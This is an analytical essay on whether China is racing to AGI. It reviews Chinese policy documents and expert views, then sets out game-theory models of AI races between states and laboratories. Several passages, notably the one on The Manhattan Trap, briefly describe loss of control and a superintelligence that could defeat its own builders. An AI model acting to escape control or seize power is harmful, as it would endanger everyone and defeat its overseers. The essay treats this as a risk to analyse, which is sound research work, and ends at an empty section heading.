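China's main plan for AI is the "AI+" Initiative. The State Council (2025), the executive branch of the central government, set it out in August 2025 in a document addressed to every province and ministry. The council asks them to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. Its practical examples include crop breeding, farm machinery, virtual teachers, health assistants, care for the elderly and AI agents for jobs that employers struggle to fill. The main targets concern how widely people use the technology.

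| By | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Broad integration of AI with the six fields; new smart devices and AI agents reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent |
| 2030 | The rate rises above 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" becomes a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China has fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and society |

The council did not define the penetration rate. It counts AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, robots and wearables among the new devices, so China might get some way towards 70 per cent just by replacing its old phones. None of these targets concerns how capable the best model should be, and neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the document.

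The council also wants new model architectures, more efficient training, better domestic AI chips and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A country trying to build AGI would want all of these too. The absence of the word "AGI" is good evidence of what Beijing told its officials to work on, but it doesn't rule out an interest in frontier AI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, goes a little further. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises to encourage AI agents, AI for robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". The post also points out that general AI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Still, according to Trivium China's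 *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), this is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its brain science projects.

The planners use more urgent language elsewhere in the plan. They call for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools and several other technologies, but promise only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters and only exploration for general AI. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan notes that AGI was absent from the government's 2026 work report. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing over several years but has not staked the country's future on it.

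Observers disagree about how enthusiastic the plan is. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed its confident tone. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and noted military metaphors and talk of winning "the strategic initiative". He thinks the plan is strikingly similar to America's AI Action Plan. But Beijing can be very ambitious about AI and still have only a mild interest in AGI.

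The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes a plan that treats AI as a general-purpose technology and gives priority to broad deployment. But Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, so it may not regard AI as comparable to electricity.

### One term with two meanings

The phrase in the plan, 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". But tongyong means "in general use", so the phrase can equally mean "general-purpose AI". English definitions of AGI usually compare the system with human intelligence, whereas in the Chinese term, as Costigan points out, "general" describes the uses of the tool. Officials use tongyong for ordinary products too. An official manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown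 University, calls for three to five "general purpose large models" in wide industrial use.

The modest reading doesn't fit the Five-Year Plan very well, though. Models that a bank, a hospital and a car factory can all use are already on sale, so there would be no need to explore pathways towards them. The planners probably had a more advanced system in mind, but they left open what it would be and how to build it.

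Chinese specialists disagree about both. The dominant view in Washington and Silicon Valley is that developers will reach AGI by training language models with ever more computing power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If officials share that view, the humanoid robots in the plan are partly a route to AGI, and Americans who look only for giant training runs would miss it.

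### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, argues in his 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. In the central passage, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that a race needs two competitors who are trying to win, yet almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the story is in the West. Many of them stand to gain from it through investments, lighter regulation or influence.

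A claim can be true even if its promoters benefit from it, so the argument depends on the evidence about China. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment on the model of the Manhattan Project. The leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports.

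The article does not give the number of advisers who hold these views. People who doubted in 2025 that AGI was close have since seen another year of rapid progress. The Five-Year Plan, which has a clause on general AI, also came later. The plan is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's findings, but it is a small step in the direction they said Beijing had not taken.

Other China specialists have reached similar conclusions. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support, but it quotes several independent specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead, and that the AI+ Initiative continues this approach. Graham Webster of Stanford sees no "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion, unlike the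 American story in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and begins a new era for humanity. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese developers are racing, but for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributes this to Beijing's priorities and the constraints on the industry.

HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises an April 2026 working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, political economists at Harvard, who call China's strategy "diffusion-forward", meaning that adoption comes first. More than 2,000 government funds take stakes in companies and have channelled trillions of yuan into chips, robots and other strategic sectors. Local governments quickly adopt central targets. In the paper's main case, the city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots, so that the company would join the local car industry's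 supply chain. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth in December.

This is better evidence of priorities than the wording of any plan, because a city can't spend the same 200 million yuan on both factory robots and a frontier laboratory. But one company's success doesn't show that the strategy works in general. Chen and Rithmire find that AI deployment is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. Chinese organisations have also been slow to adopt the cloud services through which most of them would use AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing for DigiChina, cites a utilisation rate of about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

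### Chinese companies that want AGI

Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI, the goal that Americans attribute to China's government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create AGI, and the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have stated similar ambitions. Private companies build frontier AI in the United States too, so it would be inconsistent to count OpenAI's ambition as evidence that the United States is racing but dismiss DeepSeek's because it isn't state policy.

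The Chinese companies have less to spend. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised in its funding rounds and stock-market listing with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The comparison is rough at best, because Zhipu is a start-up, whereas Alibaba can pay for AI out of its revenue from shopping and cloud services, and the Microsoft figure leaves out most of the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres. The gap in computing power is probably even larger. Anthropic cites a forecast in which Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. The forecast leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies already own, rent abroad or smuggle in, but few other Chinese manufacturers could make up the difference.

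Links between these companies and the armed forces appear to be weak. Paul Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that all the developers of China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the military. This is a sweeping claim about links that companies and armies often keep secret, but it is consistent with what the companies sell.

Costigan thinks the government has made clear to companies how far they may go. They may discuss AGI and work on it, but official policy steers them towards upgrading existing industries and using scarce computing power efficiently. Chief executives everywhere also have reasons to exaggerate their aims, since grand goals attract researchers and investors. The Chinese companies' statements are therefore evidence that some of them want to race to AGI, but they have far fewer resources than American companies,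 and their government mostly wants them to do something else.

### Unwilling, unconvinced or short of chips

A government might put adoption first because it does not want to reach AGI before anyone else, because it wants to but doubts that AGI is near, or because it wants to and believes AGI is near but lacks the chips. These reasons would produce much the same policy today, but very different policies if China obtained more chips or if AI improved dramatically.

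Scarcity explains part of the strategy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Schaefer also attributes the Five-Year Plan's emphasis on efficient computing to American export controls.

But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the preference predates the shortage. The United States imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, whereas China's Internet+ initiative promoted the use of a new technology across industries in much the same way in 2015. Sheehan also says AI+ matches how the leadership imagined AI six years ago. Lack of money is an even weaker explanation at the national level. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, according to Triolo's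 contribution to the DigiChina forum. A state that could direct that much credit could have made one frontier laboratory a national project.

How Beijing distributes its chips is probably the best test of whether China is racing towards AGI. A country that wanted AGI first and had few chips would have more reason to gather them for a single developer than a country with many. China is instead building a national network that shares chips out by pooling computing power and sending work to data centres with spare capacity, and the Five-Year Plan aims to reduce costs for small firms. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise chips for an AGI project. A government that can monitor and schedule computing across the country could later commandeer it, but chips scattered among many data centres are poorly suited to training one very large model. The clearest sign of a change would be for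 the state to build the giant clusters it is now studying and reserve them for one or two laboratories.

Beijing has also accepted delay at the frontier to become more self-reliant. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the same congressional advisory commission that called for an American AGI programme in 2024, describes official pressure on laboratories to use domestic hardware. A government rushing to reach AGI would let its best developers train on the best chips they could get. The pressure is consistent with China caring more about long-term self-reliance than about being first in the next few years, but also with it expecting to race later and fearing it would be cut off from foreign chips.

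Secrecy would be another sign. A state that expected AGI to confer a decisive advantage would be foolish to let its companies give away their best models, yet the State Council promotes open-source AI and encourages universities to give course credit for contributing to it. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina forum that when computing power is scarce, it makes commercial sense for a company to give its models away and compete on efficiency. If so, openness might not outlast the shortage, and Chorzempa notes that nothing in the plan stops companies such as Alibaba from closing their models. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. This suggests some official caution, perhaps about leaks or arrests, but it falls far short of closing the laboratories to outsiders.

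China's procurement policies and subsidies also reward companies for using Chinese hardware. Sun reports that the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips because public contracts in effect require this. A company could benefit from all these incentives without getting any closer to AGI. A large state contract for a secret training run would be much stronger evidence of racing.

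The evidence up to October 2026 suggests that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI now, but it is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do if it became convinced that AGI was close. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would explain some of the lack of urgency in China's plans. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI. China's current plans do not refute that forecast, because it was about how Beijing would respond to systems that did not yet exist.

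Beijing's lack of interest in a sprint does not mean that it would agree to a slower pace. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, reports that the Chinese authorities think the United States is welcome to restrain its own systems if it fears them, but do not intend to slow their own progress in response. Around the time of the September summit, *Beijing Review*, a state-run weekly, published Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), which warns that if each side expects the other to exploit any restraint, acceleration will look rational to both. An opinion article in a state magazine is better evidence of how China wants foreigners to see it than of what its leaders intend, but a government trying to rally its people for a race would be unlikely to publish it.

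### The race among American companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke agree that there is a race to AGI, but say it is between US companies. The leading companies are openly pursuing AGI and together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it. Their chief executives also suggest dates for it, while neither of the Chinese plans gives a date for general AI. Costigan notes that Amodei predicted in January 2026 that something equivalent to AGI could arrive within 12 to 24 months, and in February Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a near-term thing".

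Some people who worried about the speed of this contest have joined it anyway. According to Transformer, the researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021 left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. The two companies are now among each other's closest rivals.

Even this contest is not strictly a race, since a company that built AGI second could still sell its models. But companies have reason to hurry even if they don't believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Investors, customers and talented researchers tend to go to whichever company seems to be ahead, so a company that falls behind can lose them long before anyone builds AGI.

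The American government's goal is less clear than its language suggests. Trump's advisers disagree about AGI, and one at the White House, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Beijing wants Chinese models to lead the world's open-source AI. On these definitions, the two governments have much the same goal, which is to win foreign users rather than to reach AGI.

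Most of the companies hurrying towards AGI are under American jurisdiction. The US government could therefore slow them by law without China's consent, although Chinese laboratories would then have a better chance of catching up.

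## When is racing the rational choice?

American AI companies say they are racing and spend as though they were, but this doesn't show that speed is the best strategy for any of them, even if they are purely selfish. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but winning at it won't earn them a prize. She also compares AI developers to rival cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and seeing another city pull hard doesn't reveal which, so it is a poor reason to pull harder.

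The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others. They also use it to justify giving up on agreements, since they assume that their rivals will never stop. Both justifications require that moving faster benefits those who do it. The claim "They are racing, so we must" therefore depends on the payoffs, and a simple game-theory model shows when it is true.

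### One game with three answers

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10, unless racing causes a catastrophe, such as loss of control over the AI, in which case both states get −100. The chance of catastrophe is q if one state races and p if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer always wins, and two racers are equally likely to win. These payoffs are invented, but the method works with any others.

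Suppose that q is 5 per cent and p is 10 per cent. A lone racer wins 95 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The state that held back gets 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5. If both race, the expected gains and losses from winning and losing cancel out, leaving each with only the expected loss from catastrophe, 0.10 × (−100) = −10. Racing beats restraint whether the rival holds back (4.5 against 0) or races (−10 against −14.5). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race and get −10 when both could have had 0 by holding back.

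If q rises to 12 per cent and p to 15 per cent, a lone racer gets 0.88 × 10 − 12 = −3.2, so neither state wants to race against a rival that holds back. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets −8.8 − 12 = −20.8, worse than the −15 it would get by racing too. Each state now does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either may leave to chase a hare if he doubts the other.

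If q stays at 12 per cent but p is 25 per cent, two states that both race get −25 each. Even a state that is certain its rival will race does better by holding back, which gives it −20.8.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% with one racer, 10% with two | 4.5 | −10 | −14.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 12% with one racer, 15% with two | −3.2 | −15 | −20.8 | Do what the rival does |
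| 12% with one racer, 25% with two | −3.2 | −25 | −20.8 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

In general, racing against a rival that holds back pays if 10 − 110q is above 0, which means that q must be below about 9 per cent. Racing against a rival that races pays if p is below 10 per cent plus nine-tenths of q. "They are racing, so we must" depends only on this second condition, which is mostly about how much danger the second racer adds. If one racer already creates nearly all the danger, the other may as well join. (The two conditions also allow a game of chicken. With q at 5 per cent and p at 20 per cent, each state wants to race only if the other doesn't.)

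The size of the stakes matters just as much. If winning is worth only 5 and losing −5, the risks that produced the prisoner's dilemma make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does, though only narrowly. A lone racer gets −0.25, and a state facing a racer gets −9.75 by holding back and −10 by racing too. Doubling the original stakes, to 20 for winning and −20 for losing, has the opposite effect and produces a prisoner's dilemma even at risks of 12 and 25 per cent. Two people who agree on every risk can therefore still disagree about whether to race if they value winning differently.

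In an ordinary arms race, the winner's weapon does not usually destroy the winner too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which nuclear weapons cost 1 to build and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If only one state builds them, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build them, the result is a standoff and each loses 1. Building is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does. People who apply this model to AI leave out the possibility that the winner's own weapon destroys both sides.

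### How competition erodes safety

The game treats racing as a yes-or-no choice, but developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. It was first a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then a journal article in 2016, and much later work builds on it.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety effort s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e is the level of enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and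 at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. On this scale, the states in the game above have an enmity of about 0.18, because they lose far more from catastrophe than from defeat.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, μ is 2 and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety effort from 100 to 99 per cent raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so both teams take full precautions. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. All five cut their precautions until the chance of disaster reaches 60 per cent.

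The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes disaster less likely, and fewer teams usually do. A larger μ also helps, because capability then counts for more relative to cutting precautions. Surprisingly, information about capability can make disaster more likely. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and at enmity 1 its safety effort equals the size of its lead. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take that risk. In this model, teams are never in more danger when they don't know any team's capability,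 including their own. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is trying to build the AI, so their model leaves out the choice not to build it. Each team also chooses its precautions only once and can't respond when a rival takes fewer precautions. These limits matter for policy because an agreement to slow down usually depends on each side being able to stop and to notice when the other hasn't.

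### Two governments

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply it to two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one with fewer precautions. They assume that one of the countries will build AGI. The country that builds it first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If either country accelerates, each loses c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of building AGI first.

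Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and in a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if it is less. For example, if coming first is worth 20 more than coming second and the careful country has a 30 per cent chance of coming first, the gain is 4, so mutual restraint is stable if c is above 4.

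In this model, however, restraint is never the best response to a rival that accelerates. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost c, so the other adds no danger by accelerating too. Setting p equal to q in the worked game has the same effect. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and note that strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. The model is a poor test of the claim that a country must race because its rival does, since that claim is true by assumption.

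They also consider countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn returns from less advanced AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier if the slow path earns more during that period and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Suppose that accelerating would bring a net gain of 3 if AGI arrived in the current round. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, the slow path has to earn only 0.33 more per round than acceleration to keep both countries on it. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 3 more. A threat to retaliate in a later round is also weaker when AGI may arrive first. On this account, countries should find it easier to agree to slow down while they think AGI is distant, although they also see the least need to do so then.

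*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' own premises. A race makes sense only if superintelligence suddenly gives its first owner a military advantage large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, and if governments know this. But a rival that knows this also has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The leader could avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, which is hard with huge data centres. It could also avoid one if its rival expected to win, but then the leader might well lose the race. Rendall and colleagues add a more familiar route to war, as they expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

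The same premises make losing control more dangerous, since an AI that can defeat a rival superpower can also defeat the country that built it. Sudden progress leaves little time to discover that something is wrong, and competition shortens that time further. Even a superintelligence that its builders control would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end the liberal democracy that Americans are told they are racing to protect. A leader who expected to hold that power might value winning more than the citizens would.

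The argument works best against people who claim a huge prize and a modest risk. In the worked game, anyone can make racing look rational by raising the value of winning while holding q and p constant. But they can't hold q and p constant if the power that makes the prize so large also makes accidents and preventive war more likely. However, the argument doesn't show that the risks grow enough to outweigh the prize, and Katzke and Futerman give a case in which they don't. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, with results it considers just as bad. The United States would then build superintelligence, even at the risk of human extinction.

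They conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt. Two payoffs in their example seem to be swapped. Read in the usual way, their table gives a state more for cooperating with a rival that defects than for defecting too, so cooperation would always be best. Switching those two entries makes the table match their description, with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

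*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the two states are equal. Each can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause for maximum safety. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. If catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause. If it isn't, and the two are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes, the model produces either a stag hunt or an outcome that symmetrical models miss, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. A leader with a large margin can be careful and still expect to win, whereas a follower may be able to win only by cutting corners. American officials who fear that China would exploit a pause have this outcome in mind.

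More uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage both leave more room for a pause. Roussel and colleagues admit that this room currently looks limited, but they think it is growing, partly because researchers have signed open letters about the danger and 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the players in this game are governments, and letters and polls are indirect evidence of how governments see the risk. The 15 per cent is also a judgement, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 call for a prohibition.

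Governments have more options than racing and pausing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. When the game is played only once, both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding an option can therefore make the outcome worse, because a state that holds back must also worry that its rival will sabotage it.

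### Three companies

Like states, companies share the danger with their rivals, but they compete for customers and revenue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the model, racing laboratories complete the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut that chance to 6 per cent.

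In the model, a single laboratory is less willing to delay than the three would be together, because it bears only a third of the danger it creates and a month's delay hurts its chances of winning the market. It accepts a month's delay only if this reduces the cumulative danger by at least 8.3 percentage points, and the contest for the market accounts for 7.5 of those points. The three together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points, since some laboratory wins the market however long it takes.

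A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction from a common rule. For anyone who believes the model, that drop would still be worth a large sacrifice. But the laboratory that slows down bears most of the loss and shares the benefit with everyone.

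These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and calculates how much the market must reward speed for them to do so. Of the two periods, therefore, only the 69 months is a result. If the racing period lasts 36 months, the common rule extends it to 84. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no reward for speed would make the laboratories race as hard as he assumes.

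The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly halts capability research by cutting it to 0.06 per cent of computing power. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent. The model is stronger evidence that competition makes laboratories go faster than they would jointly choose than it is for any particular speed. Competition also explains why the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, doesn't slow the laboratories in the model.

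Leakage of findings between laboratories weakens the argument that a lead would last, and it could also weaken the incentive to race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

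More competitors generally mean more danger. According to Gan, in a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the industry devotes more of a fixed pool of resources to speed when more developers share it. In Gan's own model, each new laboratory brings its own computing power, and the share that each devotes to capability research rises from 11 per cent with two laboratories to 50 with three and 95 with four. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested merging teams to reduce this danger, but a merger would also concentrate the power that Katzke and Futerman want to keep dispersed.

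Companies can also hold back because of the danger, without any rule requiring it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Catastrophe becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the risk beyond that point is low, both firms race. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

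How high the risk of disaster must be before restraint benefits both firms depends on how much profit they give up. Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms develop at full speed, and that safety research moves half as fast as full-speed development. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, so both firms do better by pacing than by racing if racing would bring a risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, and a company that also cared about everyone else would slow down at a lower risk.

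### If nobody can check

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and conclude that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, neglect the alternatives, and underestimate the dangers, including nuclear instability. The strongest reason to race is to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but they point out that an agreement under which nobody gains one would serve that purpose equally well, and carefully designed deterrence might too.

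In the worked game, they raise q and p, reduce the value of winning and try to bring about mutual restraint. Each change makes racing less attractive, but the size of the change needed depends on the starting point. If winning is worth 10 and the risks are 5 and 10 per cent, halving the value of winning is enough to make restraint the best choice, but if winning is worth 20, halving it only brings back the original prisoner's dilemma. The argument is right that these changes favour restraint, but its conclusion about everyone's interest requires numbers that nobody has.

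The best reply is that neither side could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute answered the 2025 call for a prohibition by pointing to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. If America stopped and China secretly continued, America would face the worst outcome short of catastrophe.

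The strength of this reply depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification alone doesn't help, since a state that knows its rival is holding back has all the more reason to race. Inspectors help only if they catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond, and if the fear of that response outweighs the gain from cheating. In a stag hunt, a state wants to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will. With risks of 12 and 15 per cent, it needs to be at least 64 per cent sure. If two racers face a 25 per cent risk, verification is unnecessary, because restraint is best even when the rival cheats.

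Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that even very imperfect verification could be enough for cooperation. With their payoffs, corrected as above, a state would have to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. The gap between 11 and 64 per cent shows how much their optimism depends on their view that a race would be disastrous compared with cooperation. They also suggest that two states might trust each other because each knows that the other is rational. But in a stag hunt, racing is also rational for a state that expects its rival to race, so two rational states can remain stuck in a race.

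Arms-control agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets, according to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman draw on. Such agreements work best when the weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet be using its product.

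This seems too optimistic. An ordinary commercial model may need the same kind of data centre, and a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are computing. A treaty that covered all frontier training would solve that problem, but it would restrict an industry that the economy increasingly depends on. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed less computing power.

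Restraint is also harder to sustain when violations take longer to discover. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment, and the longer that time is, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival reacts. Openness makes the world safer in this model, whereas in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors it made disaster more likely. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that keep choosing can also use it to punish cheating. Openness is therefore most useful when rivals have agreed on how to respond to a violation, and it may do harm when they have no agreement.

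### What the payoffs really are

Nobody can derive the true payoffs from a model. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for a catastrophe, though not specifically for one caused by a lone racer. In the worked game, a lone racer stops gaining when the risk reaches 9 per cent, which is within that range. The payoff assigned to catastrophe is just as important. Someone who sets it at −1,000, because a catastrophe might mean extinction, would race alone only if the risk was below 1 per cent.

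The players may also disagree about which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and name this as another limitation. Suppose Washington believes the risks are 5 and 10 per cent, while Beijing believes they are 12 and 15. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race in response, though it would have preferred to hold back. Better evidence about the danger could do more to prevent a race than better inspections, provided that both governments accept it.

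The other open question is how much a country gains by being first. In the RAND model, A and B include the benefits of adopting AGI as well as those of building it. If a country that comes second can adopt the technology and gain nearly as much, the difference between A and B is small, and even a modest shared risk makes mutual restraint stable. People who expect AI's benefits to come mainly from adoption are in effect claiming that this difference is small, while Aschenbrenner claims it is enormous. The evidence on whether leads last has not yet settled this disagreement.

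## Is AI spreading gradually, as earlier technologies did?

How much a country gains by building the best AI first depends partly on how long people take to put it to use. A rival that gets a new system four months later loses very little if firms and public bodies need twenty years to reorganise around it, but if they need only four months, the leader can finish reorganising before the rival starts. People who expect gradual change point out that factories took decades to adopt electricity, although engineers saw its advantages from the start.

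### Four stages and what slows them

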